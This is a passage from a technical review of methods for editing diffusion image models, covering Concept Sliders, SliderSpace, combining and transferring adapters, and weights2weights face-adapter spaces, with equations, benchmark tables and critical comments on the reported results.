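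PixArt and SDXL-Lightning differ in their training data, text encoders and training methods, so CompCon cannot show where the flames came from. If it compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, the fine-tuning would be the only possible source of a difference. The output would also be more useful to an owner than a list of words, because "brown carpet in prompts about pets" describes both the change and the prompts it affects, while "cat" identifies only the prompts. But the method can find only attributes that the image-reading model detects and CLIP can measure, and both may miss subtle changes to a face or a colour palette.

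## Training sliders and applying them to a fine-tuned model

*Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) uses a model's response to words as the training signal for a slider, a small adapter for one attribute. This suits the owner of a single personalised model who wants to make the man in it older or give him a beard. The owner has no other adapters to compare the model with, and can't tell from the file which singular direction, if any, affects beards. The model already responds to the word "bearded", but adding it to the prompt often changes the picture's layout too, and gives little control over how much beard appears.

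### Learning a direction from two prompts

A slider for age needs a target prompt $c_t$ ("a person"), a positive prompt $c_+$ ("an old person") and a negative prompt $c_-$ ("a young person"). Training should make pictures $X$ that fit the positive prompt more likely and pictures that fit the negative one less likely:

$$P_{\theta^*}(X\mid c_t)\propto P_\theta(X\mid c_t)\left(\frac{P_\theta(c_+\mid X)}{P_\theta(c_-\mid X)}\right)^{\eta}$$

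Here $\theta$ stands for the original model, $\theta^*$ for the model with the slider, and $\eta$ for the size of the shift. Bayes' rule replaces $P(c_+\mid X)$ with $P(X\mid c_+)P(c_+)/P(X)$, and $P(X)$ cancels in the ratio. Taking the gradient of the logarithm with respect to $X$ removes the remaining constants, which leaves the gradients of $\log P(X\mid c)$ for the three prompts. At any given noise level, a diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to this gradient. The formula therefore becomes a target for the noise prediction:

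$$\epsilon^*=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_t)+\eta\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_+)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_-)\right]$$

The frozen model computes all three predictions on the right. Training adjusts only the slider, until the model with the slider attached predicts $\epsilon^*$ for the plain prompt "a person". *FreeSliders* (2025), which proposes an alternative that needs no training, describes the loss as the mean squared error between this prediction and $\epsilon^*$. The model produces the noisy latents by partly denoising random noise, so this version requires no photographs.

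The difference between "old" and "young" contains everything the model associates with age. If it tends to draw old people with lighter skin, the slider will learn to lighten skin. To reduce such entanglement, Gandikota and colleagues name the attributes to hold fixed, such as race, in both prompts:

$$\epsilon^*=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_t)+\eta\sum_{p}\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,(c_+,p))-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,(c_-,p))\right]$$

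One term might compare "Asian old person" with "Asian young person". Since both prompts name the same race, most of the unwanted shift cancels. This protects only the listed attributes. The method sums the terms rather than averaging them, so a longer list produces a larger shift unless the user lowers $\eta$.

The frozen model can be the base model or the personalised one. A slider trained on the base model can be reused for other subjects. Training on the personalised model takes a separate run for each subject, but the identifier word could then be one of the attributes held fixed, with "an old [V] man" and "a young [V] man" as the prompts. If the model draws the same man for both, less of the difference would come from a change of identity. Gandikota and colleagues did not test this. They used SDXL and, to a lesser extent, Stable Diffusion 1.4, without personalisation.

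### Learning a direction from pairs of pictures

Some attributes are hard to put into words, for example a particular eyebrow shape. For these, the slider can learn from pairs of pictures that differ in that attribute, and Gandikota and colleagues report that artists made such sliders from six to eight pairs. If $z^A_t$ and $z^B_t$ are the noisy latents of the two pictures in a pair, the loss is

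$$\lVert\epsilon_{\theta_-}(z^A_t,t,\varnothing)-\epsilon\rVert^2+\lVert\epsilon_{\theta_+}(z^B_t,t,\varnothing)-\epsilon\rVert^2$$

where $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt, $\theta_+$ is the model with the slider added, and $\theta_-$ is the model with the same slider subtracted. Suppose both pictures show a woman with red hair. A weight change that helps the model predict red hair when added will hurt when subtracted, so the two terms roughly cancel. What remains is the difference between the pictures.

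Another image generator can supply the image pairs. StyleGAN, an older type of face generator, has internal values that each control one facial feature. By changing one value at a time, Gandikota and colleagues made pairs for cheekbone structure, the width of the left side of the face and the distance between the eyes. They show examples in which the resulting sliders worked, but did not measure the effect.

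*LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) also uses both signs of an adapter's strength. It trains a small adapter on very little data to switch the lights in a scene on or off. It then runs the model with the adapter at strengths $+s$ and $-s$ and extracts a direction in the model's predictions from the two runs. The sign determines whether the lights are on.

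### Setting the scale and the starting step

The user can change a slider's scale $\alpha$ when generating a picture, as with any adapter. A negative value reverses the edit, but this works better for some attributes than others. *Concept Sliders* (2023) tested 15 sliders at 12 scales and found roughly symmetrical changes in CLIP score for attributes with a clear opposite, such as expensive and cheap. Negative scales had little effect for attributes such as glasses, presumably because most faces have no glasses to remove.

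A slider's scale has no fixed meaning. When He and colleagues reran the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 as a baseline, they used scales from 1 to 128. They also left the cross-attention layers unchanged, while the version in *FreeSliders* changes only attention layers. Two sliders for the same attribute can therefore alter different parts of the network, and a scale that works for one may be far too weak or too strong for the other.

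Applying the slider from the start can change the picture's layout, so Gandikota et al. set $\alpha$ to zero for the first steps. Switching it on later preserved more of the original picture but weakened the edit, which a larger scale can partly offset. Time steps count down from 1,000, and in tests on 2,500 pictures, switching the slider on between steps 850 and 750 gave the best compromise. With 50 evenly spaced denoising steps, the slider is therefore off for about the first 8 to 12. He et al. waited until step 500. In a personalised model, the subject's own adapter should presumably stay on throughout, since the early steps also shape the subject.

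### Tests of Concept Sliders

The main test compared text-trained sliders with two methods that need no training. Prompt-to-Prompt adds a word to the prompt and reuses the cross-attention of the original picture. Composition adds the noise prediction for a second prompt during generation. Each cell in the table below gives the increase in CLIP score for the intended attribute, followed by the LPIPS distance from the original picture.

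| Edit | Slider | Prompt-to-Prompt | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.93 / 0.06 | 1.10 / 0.15 | 3.14 / 0.13 |
| Hair | 5.59 / 0.10 | 3.45 / 0.15 | 5.14 / 0.15 |
| Sky | 1.56 / 0.13 | 0.43 / 0.15 | 1.55 / 0.14 |
| Rusty | 7.60 / 0.09 | 7.67 / 0.25 | 6.67 / 0.18 |

The sliders had the lowest LPIPS for every edit. They also had the largest effect for age and hair, but for the sky their effect was about the same as composition's. Each slider ran at one positive scale, so the table doesn't show how the methods compare at other strengths.

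The age slider changed the apparent race or gender in 10 per cent of 2,500 pictures, compared with 33 per cent for Prompt-to-Prompt and 38 per cent for composition. Without the prompts that hold other attributes fixed, the slider's rate rose to 36 per cent. Without the low-rank limit, it rose to 19 per cent, and LPIPS rose from 0.06 to 0.23. Even 10 per cent would be a serious failure rate for a personalised model, because a picture with a different apparent race or gender no longer shows the same person. The test also counted only changes in race and gender, the kind of attribute the training protects. A change to the shape of the nose would affect only LPIPS, and the tests did not include an identity score.

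Gandikota and colleagues trained the picture-pair version on an existing set of faces with small and large eyes, and measured the eye region with a face-parsing network. The slider scored 1.75 on the change in eye size, close to the 1.84 in the training pairs, with an LPIPS of 0.06. They write that eye area grew 2.75-fold, which agrees with their table if 1.75 is the increase relative to the original. Custom Diffusion scored 0.97, which on that reading means it nearly doubled the eye area, but its LPIPS was 0.23. It was trained on the large-eyed faces alone, and its pictures often had blonde hair. Textual Inversion, trained on the same faces, often added blue eyes.

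Two sliders were meant to improve picture quality. Raters found distorted hands in 62 per cent of 150 SDXL pictures. With a "fix hands" slider and the same prompts and starting noise, the figure fell to 22 per cent. Raters also preferred pictures made with a general "repair" slider in 80.39 per cent of comparisons. However, FID improved when the slider moved the pictures towards more distortion, so it would have been a poor guide to choosing the slider's scale.

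### Finding sliders without naming attributes

Concept Sliders require the user to know what to change. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, let the variation in a model's pictures suggest the attributes. Their method starts from one prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and generates about 5,000 samples with different starting noise. At each denoising step, it estimates the finished picture from the current latent and the predicted noise:

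$$\tilde z_{0,t}=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ describes how much of the original signal remains at step $t$. The method then computes the principal components $v_1,v_2,\dots$ of the estimated pictures' CLIP vectors and trains one adapter for each. If $\Delta\phi_i$ is the change in a picture's CLIP vector when adapter $i$ is attached, the loss is

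$$L=\sum_i\left(1-\cos(\Delta\phi_i,v_i)\right)$$

The cosine depends on the direction of the change but not its size, so the scales of these sliders are arbitrary too. The principal components are perpendicular in CLIP space, which discourages two sliders from having the same visible effect, though the weight changes may not be perpendicular.

The adapters modify cross-attention. Rank-1 adapters worked better than higher-rank ones given the same amount of training, and the benefit of adding components levelled off at about 40. In the published version, Gandikota and colleagues report that discovering a set of sliders takes about 65 minutes on one A100 GPU, eight times faster than training the same number of Concept Sliders. If the set is the 64 sliders they mention elsewhere, training one Concept Slider takes roughly eight minutes.

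The sliders come without names, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that can read images, labelled them by comparing pictures with and without each slider. The labels for "monster" included "Spiky", "Metallic Armor" and "Mechanical". Some labels were doubtful. For example, one slider for "scientist" was labelled "Black Lab Technician", although its pictures could equally show a scientist.

Most experiments used SDXL-DMD, a distilled version of SDXL, meaning one trained further to produce a picture in fewer steps, here four. Distillation also makes pictures from the same prompt look more alike. Gandikota and colleagues report that switching on three sliders chosen at random from 32 made the pictures 40 per cent more varied, while the match to the prompt stayed about the same. In a user study, people judged grids of these pictures more diverse than SDXL-DMD's in 72.4 per cent of comparisons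 and more useful in 66.0 per cent. Compared with the original SDXL's, they judged them more diverse in 65.3 per cent, more useful in 61.2 per cent and more creative in 59.2 per cent. These last three percentages would match 32, 30 and 29 wins out of 49, so the study may have been small. With 49 comparisons, 59.2 per cent would not be clearly better than chance.

In a larger study of artistic styles, Gandikota and colleagues trained 64 SliderSpace sliders for the prompt "artwork in the style of a famous artist" and compared the pictures with a hand-made catalogue of 4,388 artists' styles that SDXL can imitate. SliderSpace came closest to the catalogue, with an FID of 19.12, compared with 32.86 for 64 Concept Sliders, 38.84 for style names suggested by language models, and 76.08 for the plain prompt. Ten SliderSpace directions were enough to match the 64 Concept Sliders. In 1,000 comparisons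 of picture grids, users rated the SliderSpace pictures about as diverse as those made with real artists' names (54 per cent) and more useful (63 per cent).

In another experiment, the researchers trained 64 general-purpose sliders on 8,000 varied prompts. Using them with SDXL-DMD reduced its FID from 15.52 to 12.12, close to SDXL's 11.72.

### Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version

One could also use SliderSpace to look for what fine-tuning has added or removed. Both models would generate pictures from the same prompt and starting noise, and CLIP would turn them all into vectors. Comparing the first component of one model with the first of the other would be unreliable, because components with similar variance can swap places or mix. It is safer to measure how much both sets of pictures vary along the same direction. If $C_{\text{base}}$ and $C_{\text{ft}}$ are the covariance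 matrices of the two sets of CLIP vectors, the ratio for direction $v$ is

$$\rho(v)=\frac{v^{T}C_{\text{ft}}\,v}{v^{T}C_{\text{base}}\,v}$$

Suppose $v$ runs from indoor to outdoor scenes, and the variance along it is 4 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned one. Then $\rho=0.25$, and the fine-tuned model's pictures have half the spread along $v$. Computing $\rho$ along the base model's leading components would reveal variation that was lost in fine-tuning, and computing it along the fine-tuned model's leading components would reveal new variation. Training a slider for each direction with an unusual ratio would make the difference visible. A second set of pictures from the base model, made from new starting noise, would show how far the ratio departs from 1 by chance.

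Principal component analysis subtracts the average first, so if every picture of a dog now has the same wallpaper behind it, the wallpaper appears in no component. The two averages therefore need a separate comparison. A ratio near zero also doesn't prove that the model has lost an ability. The model may no longer draw dogs outdoors by default but still do so when prompted to.

CLIP may miss the colour shifts that Laria and colleagues found after personalisation. In one SliderSpace test, Gandikota and colleagues analysed the estimated pictures directly instead of their CLIP vectors, and the sliders then controlled colour, texture and shape more than content. That version could be better for finding a colour cast. FaceNet could replace CLIP for a personalised face, as it did in the SliderSpace experiments on people, where the sliders controlled attributes such as wrinkles and cheekbones.

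Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a personalised model. The closest work is SliderSpace, which shows 36 art directions for SDXL-DMD and 18 for SDXL but does not match them or measure their overlap. It also states that the sample pictures for the art experiments were generated with SDXL, so the directions attributed to SDXL-DMD probably reflect SDXL's variation. In a comparison of two models, each has to generate its own samples.

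### Adding a slider to a subject's adapter

To edit a personalised model, the user adds both weight changes to each base matrix:

$$W'=W+\Delta W_{\text{subject}}+\alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{slider}}$$

For a layer input $x$, let $s=\Delta W_{\text{subject}}\,x$ be the subject's contribution to the output and $e=\Delta W_{\text{slider}}\,x$ the slider's. The squared length of their sum is

$$\lVert s+\alpha e\rVert^2=\lVert s\rVert^2+\alpha^2\lVert e\rVert^2+2\alpha\,(s\cdot e).$$

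If $s$ and $e$ are perpendicular, the last term is zero and the slider leaves the output along $s$ unchanged. Otherwise, the slider also strengthens or weakens the subject. Suppose the subject contributes $2u_1$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors. One slider contributes $u_2$ at scale 1, and another contributes $0.6u_1+0.8u_2$, which has the same length but overlaps with the subject.

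| Scale $\alpha$ | Output with perpendicular slider | Output with overlapping slider |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | $2u_1-3u_2$ | $0.2u_1-2.4u_2$ |
| 1 | $2u_1+u_2$ | $2.6u_1+0.8u_2$ |
| 3 | $2u_1+3u_2$ | $3.8u_1+2.4u_2$ |

With the overlapping slider, a scale of 3 nearly doubles the subject's contribution, and a scale of −3 almost removes it. Subtracting $0.6u_1$ from the slider would prevent both changes but make the edit 20 per cent weaker. If $u_1$ affects both the shape of a man's jaw and his beard, for example, changing the beard along $u_1$ will also affect the jaw, whatever scale or projection is used in this layer.

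Two adapters can also avoid interference by responding to different inputs. *Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025), a paper on language models, expresses this condition as $A_2H_1^{T}=0$, where $H_1$ contains the inputs from the first adapter's task and $A_2$ is the second adapter's input matrix. The paper found that real inputs usually vary in every available direction, so the condition can hold only approximately. It would also stop a slider from working on the subject, because a beard slider that doesn't respond to the inputs for this man can't give him a beard. The slider should respond to the subject's inputs but change different parts of the output than the first adapter does.

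Even perpendicular outputs in every matrix do not guarantee a clean edit, because attention multiplies queries by keys. Suppose the subject's adapter changes a query $q$ by $\delta q$ and the slider changes a key $k$ by $\delta k$. The attention score is then

$$(q+\delta q)\cdot(k+\delta k)=q\cdot k+\delta q\cdot k+q\cdot\delta k+\delta q\cdot\delta k.$$

The last term appears only when both adapters are active, so it is absent from training if the adapters are trained separately on the base model. Training the slider on the personalised model would at least include this interaction.

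Separately trained adapters do overlap. In *LILAC*, Lupaşcu, Ripa and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between adapters for different people, on a scale where 0 means that their subspaces are perpendicular. The mean was 0.106, 5.3 times the 0.020 they found for random adapters of the same size. They avoid the problem by adding people to a scene one at a time, with only one adapter active in each pass. That doesn't work for a slider that has to act while the model is drawing the subject. They also measured pairs of people, and a face adapter and a beard slider may overlap more or less than two faces do.

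Removing the overlap may not help much. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, trained SDXL adapters for 30 subjects and combined them in all 435 pairs, generating four pictures per pair with each method. To make the adapters' outputs perpendicular, they used random masks that let only one of the two adapters contribute to each entry of a layer's output. By majority vote, five raters preferred plain addition to this method in 81.3 per cent of cases. Because the masks discard about half of each adapter's output, they also tested random deletion without the perpendicularity constraint. The constrained version won only 52.7 per cent of comparisons with random deletion, so making the outputs perpendicular added almost nothing, at least when done with random masks.

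*LoRI* (2025) makes language-model adapters nearly perpendicular to one another by keeping one of each adapter's two thin matrices fixed at random values during training. The paper describes the remaining interference as typically minor, but small overlaps can add up. Fifty perpendicular contributions of length 1 have a combined length of about 7. If every pair instead has a cosine of 0.1, the combined length is about 17. The *Concept Sliders* paper claims that more than 50 sliders can be combined without loss of quality, but its only evidence is example pictures.

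### Using a slider on a related model

Applying a slider trained on the base model to a fine-tuned one assumes that the same weight change still has the same effect. The best evidence comes from *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota and Bau, 2025), which took adapters trained on SDXL and attached them, without further training, to four distilled versions of it. The table gives the percentage change in CLIP score between the original and edited pictures. The first four columns of numbers are for Concept Sliders, and the last two are for customisation adapters that add a style.

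| Model | Age | Smile | Muscular | Lego | Watercolour | Crayon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 20.4 | 19.7 | 34.6 | 32.2 | 34.3 | 32.7 |
| DMD2 | 17.8 | 21.4 | 26.7 | 26.8 | 31.4 | 27.8 |
| LCM | 27.1 | 19.5 | 33.8 | 26.0 | 29.6 | 24.7 |
| Turbo | 19.0 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 30.3 | 27.5 | 29.5 |
| Lightning | 24.8 | 14.0 | 33.2 | 29.7 | 39.2 | 32.5 |

Every adapter still worked on every model. Across the 16 transfers of sliders, the average effect was about the same as on SDXL, but individual effects ranged from 71 to 170 per cent of the original. The smile slider was more than twice as strong on Turbo as on Lightning, so a user would have to adjust the scale for each model, although Gandikota and Bau call the variations minor. The CLIP score measures only the intended change, so the table doesn't show whether the sliders began to alter other attributes. Transfer from distilled models to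 SDXL also seemed to work in examples. Those examples exclude LCM, on which the researchers had difficulty training adapters.

Directions in activation space can also transfer between models. EPFL's *Unboxing SDXL Turbo* offers an interactive demonstration of sparse autoencoder features learned from single-step SDXL Turbo. The same features change images in the multi-step SDXL base model without new training.

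Transfer was less complete for SSD-1B, a smaller model derived from SDXL. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) copied subject adapters from SDXL to SSD-1B and compared them with adapters trained there. On two of its three measures, the copied adapters scored 0.719 and 0.475. The adapters trained on SSD-1B scored 0.745 and 0.539, and the model with no adapter scored 0.521 and 0.352, so copying gave about 88 and 66 per cent of the improvement that training gave. On the third measure, the copied adapters scored slightly higher than the trained ones, at 0.300 compared with 0.294. The paper's own conversion method came close to training from scratch.

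A slider for SDXL doesn't fit a model with a different design, such as FLUX, because their matrices don't correspond, so FLUX needs its own sliders. According to the instructions for the public Concept Sliders code, in a copy on Ecosyste.ms, training sliders for FLUX is experimental and may not work as well as on SDXL. *Text Slider* (2025) takes a different approach, which aims to reduce the resources needed to train sliders, and also applies them to video.

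A personalised model is usually closer to its base than these relatives are, because a subject's adapter changes only a few directions in each matrix. Sliders should therefore transfer more easily for most prompts. But the changes concentrate on the subject that the slider has to edit, and the distillation experiments don't test this case because they use one adapter at a time. Dravid and colleagues did test sliders on personalised faces, comparing them directly with directions learned from their collection of adapters.

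## Learning attribute directions from thousands of personalised models

Sliders learn an attribute from prompts or pairs of pictures, whereas weights2weights, by Dravid and colleagues, learns it from their collection of about 65,000 rank-1 face adapters. It compares, for example, the adapters for bearded people with the rest.

### Building the space

Each adapter started from one photograph in CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no labels per picture, such as "male", "bald" or "eyeglasses". An image generator turned the photograph into ten synthetic pictures of the same person, and DreamBooth trained an adapter on them. The adapter was then assigned the photograph's labels. Dravid and colleagues used synthetic pictures because a celebrity can look very different from one photograph to the next. For the same reason, they treated two photographs of one celebrity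 as two identities and trained an adapter for each, which affects how far one can trust some later test scores.

Principal component analysis then describes each adapter $\theta$ by its coefficients $\beta_k$:

$$\theta\approx\bar\theta+\sum_{k=1}^{m}\beta_k v_k$$

Here $\bar\theta$ is the average adapter and $v_k$ is the $k$-th principal component. The data card for weights2weights lists a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 99,648 parameters, so the analysis apparently puts all parameters on a common scale first, a step the formula omits.

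The components make poor edit directions because they mix attributes. Moving along the first changes age, hair colour and hairstyle together, and the second mixes gender with complexion. They are still useful as coordinates for creating new adapters. Their coefficients follow roughly normal distributions, so drawing each one at random, with the mean and spread found in the collection, gives an adapter for a person who doesn't exist. In the published examples, such an adapter generates the same face in different scenes. The face shares features such as the jawline with its nearest neighbour in the collection but isn't a copy.

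It isn't obvious that adding and averaging adapters should give working models. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* cites earlier work on models that share the first part of their training. That work found that a model halfway between two of them usually performs about as well as they do. All adapters for one base model share its pretraining, so the same may hold for them. Grävinghoff and colleagues later tested this on adapters from the weights2weights collection, and every step on the straight line between two people's adapters produced a valid face.

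### From labels to a direction

To find a direction for an attribute, Dravid and colleagues fit a linear classifier, a weighted sum of the first 1,000 coefficients that predicts the label as closely as possible in the least-squares sense. Principal components are uncorrelated across the collection, so the weights have a simple form:

$$w_k=p(1-p)\,\frac{\mu_k^{+}-\mu_k^{-}}{\lambda_k},\qquad n=\sum_{k=1}^{1000}w_k v_k$$

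For "beard", $p$ is the share of adapters labelled as bearded, $\mu_k^+$ and $\mu_k^-$ are the average coefficients with and without a beard, and $\lambda_k$ is the variance along component $k$. The vector $n$ is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. The edit converts $n$ back to 99,648 entries and adds $s\,n$ to an adapter's weights $\theta$, where $s$ is the strength ($\alpha$ in the paper). Multiplying any list of labels by a precomputed matrix in the public files gives the weights $w_k$.

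Without the division by $\lambda_k$, the direction would be the difference between the average bearded and the average beardless adapter, which would presumably be heavily entangled with gender. The classifier can reduce this entanglement. If the coefficients encoded beards and gender separately and without error, the classifier would need only the beard information to predict the label, and $n$ would have no gender component. In practice the coefficients encode beards imperfectly, so gender helps with the prediction and $n$ includes some of it.

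The division also has a cost, which a small invented example shows. The table leaves out the constant $p(1-p)$.

| Component | Variance | Difference of averages | Weight | Distance moved, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |

In a collection of 400 adapters, half of them for people with beards, chance alone would typically produce a difference of 0.01 along the third component. That difference still gets as much weight as the real one along the second, and it moves the adapter ten standard deviations along a component where real adapters hardly vary. Using more components therefore adds noise as well as detail. Dravid and colleagues found problems with both too few and too many components when they compared directions for "goatee". With 100 components, the classifier seemed to rely on skin colour, and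 with 10,000, the edit could also change eye colour or clothes. They chose 1,000 by looking at images.

The edit is a straight line in the entries of $A$ and $B$, but not in the weight change. Take one matrix with $\Delta W=ba$, where $b$ is a column and $a$ a row, and let $n_b$ and $n_a$ be the parts of $n$ that belong to it. After the edit,

$$\Delta W_{\text{edit}}=(b+s\,n_b)(a+s\,n_a)=ba+s\,(n_b\,a+b\,n_a)+s^2\,n_b\,n_a.$$

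The weight change still has rank 1. The term $n_b\,a$ adds a new output for inputs that already triggered the subject's adapter, such as the identifier word. A slider, by comparison, adds the same weight change for every subject. This difference may help explain why weights2weights edits mostly stay with the subject. In one example, edits to a woman leave the person beside her unchanged. Dravid and colleagues did not test this explanation. At high strengths, the last term, which doesn't depend on the subject, grows fastest.

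### Edits compared with prompting and sliders

For the main test, Dravid and colleagues held out 100 celebrities, about 1,000 adapters, from the collection. They edited held-out adapters in three ways: with the weights2weights direction, with a Concept Slider trained from text prompts, and by adding the attribute to the prompt ("chubby [v] person"). They kept prompts and starting noise the same before and after each edit.

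| Edit | Measure | Prompting | Slider | weights2weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Identity score | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| | LPIPS | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| | CLIP score | 1.98 | 3.50 | 4.13 |
| Chubby | Identity score | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| | LPIPS | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| | CLIP score | 1.12 | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Narrow eyes | Identity score | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| | LPIPS | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
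| | CLIP score | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Higher is better for the identity and CLIP scores, and lower is better for LPIPS. Weights2weights has the best identity score for every edit, and the best CLIP and LPIPS scores in all but two cases. Prompting has a slightly lower LPIPS for gender, but its CLIP score is less than half that of weights2weights, so it changed the picture less partly because it edited less. The slider's CLIP score for "chubby" is 0.05 higher, but the reported margins are about ±0.5 and ±0.6, so the two methods made people about equally chubby.

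"Chubby" is the most useful comparison because the two methods had roughly the same visible effect, and any method can preserve a face by editing it less. The identity score was 0.45 with weights2weights and 0.33 with the slider. For gender, weights2weights had the stronger effect and still preserved more of the face. The eye slider did worst, lowering the identity score to 0.53 with no measurable effect on the CLIP score. It therefore changed the face without making the eyes noticeably narrower.

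Dravid and colleagues moved every adapter a fixed distance, set by the most extreme training adapter along the edit direction, rather than tuning the strength for each method. That distance may have been too large for the sliders, which could explain why they made one man look cartoonishly fat and baby-like. For gender, however, a weaker slider would have fallen even further behind on the CLIP score. A bigger disadvantage for the sliders was that they learned each attribute from a pair of prompts on a general model, while weights2weights used tens of thousands of labelled faces of the same kind as the test faces.

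In a user study, 25 people also preferred weights2weights. Each saw ten sets of pictures and chose the better edit in each pair, considering likeness, the intended change and the rest of the picture together. They chose weights2weights over the slider in 71.6 per cent of comparisons and over prompting in 87.2 per cent.

Users can add several directions to one adapter. Dravid and colleagues show up to four edits on one person, but they did not score these combinations. The edits persist across scenes and when the prompt asks for a painting. They also tried switching to the edited weights partway through denoising, as with sliders. In one picture of a man with a dog, switching at step 600 of 1,000 preserved the dog's face better than using the edited weights from the start, but made the man less chubby.

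Adding two people's complete adapters works less well, because both lie in the same space and the sum blends the two faces. An adapter for a "Pixar" style lies almost at right angles to the face space, and simply adding it to a person's adapter produced that person in the Pixar style.

### Bringing a new face into the space

An owner whose adapter has the same base model, layers and rank as the collection can add $n$ to it directly. Somebody with only one photograph needs an adapter first, and DreamBooth does badly with a single image because it learns the pose and background along with the face. Inversion avoids this by searching only within the space. It keeps the principal components fixed and adjusts their coefficients until the model predicts the noise in the photograph well:

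$$\min_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[w_t\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta(\beta)}(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right],\qquad \theta(\beta)=\bar\theta+\sum_{k=1}^{m}\beta_k v_k$$

The factor $w_t$ weights the noise levels. The paper prints "max" instead of "min", which must be a misprint, since maximising this error would train the model to predict the noise as badly as possible. The objective has no prior-preservation term. Dravid and colleagues argue that staying within the space preserves the prior instead, because every point in it is a combination of adapters trained with that term.

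They inverted 100 faces from FFHQ, a collection of portrait photographs. They also trained DreamBooth on several pictures generated from each photograph to get an approximate upper limit.

| Method | Pictures per person | Values adjusted | Time on one A100 | Identity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth, rank 1 | 1 | 99,648 | 200 s | 0.43 |
| DreamBooth, rank 1 | Several | 99,648 | 220 s | 0.69 |
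| Inversion | 1 | 10,000 | 55 s | 0.64 |

Inversion therefore closed about four-fifths of the gap between DreamBooth trained on one picture and DreamBooth trained on several. It worked best with ten times as many components as editing. With 1,000 components, the face was inconsistent, and with 20,000 the model began to copy the source photograph. Editing and inversion can use different numbers of components because, after conversion, the edit direction is an ordinary vector of adapter weights that fits any adapter in this format.

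Two other single-photograph methods came close. Celeb-Basis, which learns a vector for the text input, scored 0.60, and IP-Adapter FaceID, which feeds the face to the model through an extra module, scored 0.62. Users preferred inversion much more clearly, in 86.6 and 77.2 per cent of comparisons, but they judged match to the prompt and variety as well as likeness. (Neither percentage is a whole number out of the 200 choices that 20 users and ten sets should have produced, so some answers may be missing.)

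The same restriction limits what inversion can represent. Given a painting or a cartoon, it finds a realistic person with similar hair, jaw or nose. This can turn a cartoon into a plausible human, but it can't preserve the cartoon style. Inversion also works poorly for real people whose features are rare in the collection, returning the closest face in the space. Dravid and colleagues show examples of edits to inverted faces, but all their quantitative tests of edits used held-out adapters from the synthetic collection.

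### The effect of collection size

Dravid and colleagues rebuilt the space from smaller collections of models and measured entanglement as the absolute cosine between two attributes' directions. As the collection grew, the cosine fell on average over all pairs and for the pairs they highlighted, such as "male" and "beard", "young" and "bald", and "black hair" and "pale skin". Identity scores for inverted faces rose with collection size, towards the score DreamBooth gets from several pictures.

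The paper suggests that spurious correlations drop as the collection grows. More adapters of the same kind allow the classifier to estimate smaller differences reliably, so it can rely less on gender as a substitute for the beard itself. They would not make beards less common among men, though. Weakening that correlation as well would require adding beardless men in particular, or weighting the existing adapters so that the bearded and beardless groups contain equal shares of men.

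The cosine is also an indirect measure. It depends on the scale chosen for each parameter, and two directions at right angles can still change the same part of a face after their effects pass through the rest of the network. A more direct test would be to apply each edit to many people and count how often other attributes change, as Gandikota and colleagues did for race and gender with their age slider.

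### Dogs and cars

Dravid and colleagues repeated the procedure for 120 dog breeds and 197 types of car, using one adapter for each breed or type. Stable Diffusion generated the dog pictures, and the language model GPT-4 labelled each breed for attributes such as wavy hair. In their examples, one direction makes a small golden retriever bigger, and another turns a red van into a sports car.

These collections are so small that a good fit to the labels would prove little. The differences among 120 adapters span at most 119 dimensions, and a linear classifier that uses all 119 can normally fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. The evidence is therefore limited to a few pictures. The dog space also describes differences between breeds, so a direction for "big" may add features of large breeds, such as a longer muzzle, when it should only change the dog's size.

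*Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models* (Duszenko and Bielak, 2025) provides a larger collection for objects, with 100,000 rank-1 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 spread evenly over ten categories that include dogs, cats, cars and fruit. Each adapter has 99,648 parameters, as many as a weights2weights adapter. The paper uses the weights only to predict the category, but someone could label the roughly 10,000 dog adapters and fit edit directions to them.

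In their results, the best number of components also depends on the size of the collection. With 1,000 adapters, 200 principal components gave 42 per cent accuracy and the full weights gave 16 per cent. With 10,000 adapters, the figures were 81 and 66 per cent. With 50,000, the full weights reached 93 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for 1,000 components. One result in the same table looks wrong, and there may be a mistake in that part of the evaluation. Five summary numbers per adapter, such as the mean and the maximum, also reached 93 per cent, while the same kind of statistics computed for each layer reached only 64 per cent, although they contain far more information.

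### Replacing the linear space with an autoencoder

Grävinghoff and colleagues asked whether a neural network could describe the same face adapters better than principal components do. They trained an autoencoder on 5,734 adapters, without attribute labels. Its encoder turns an adapter into a code, and its decoder rebuilds the adapter from that code. The adapter's 99,648 numbers are split into 312 pieces of up to 320 numbers, and a transformer encodes each piece as 256 numbers, using information from the other pieces. The full code has 79,872 numbers, only a fifth fewer than the adapter. The autoencoder may still have an advantage because its decoder has learned what working adapters look like.

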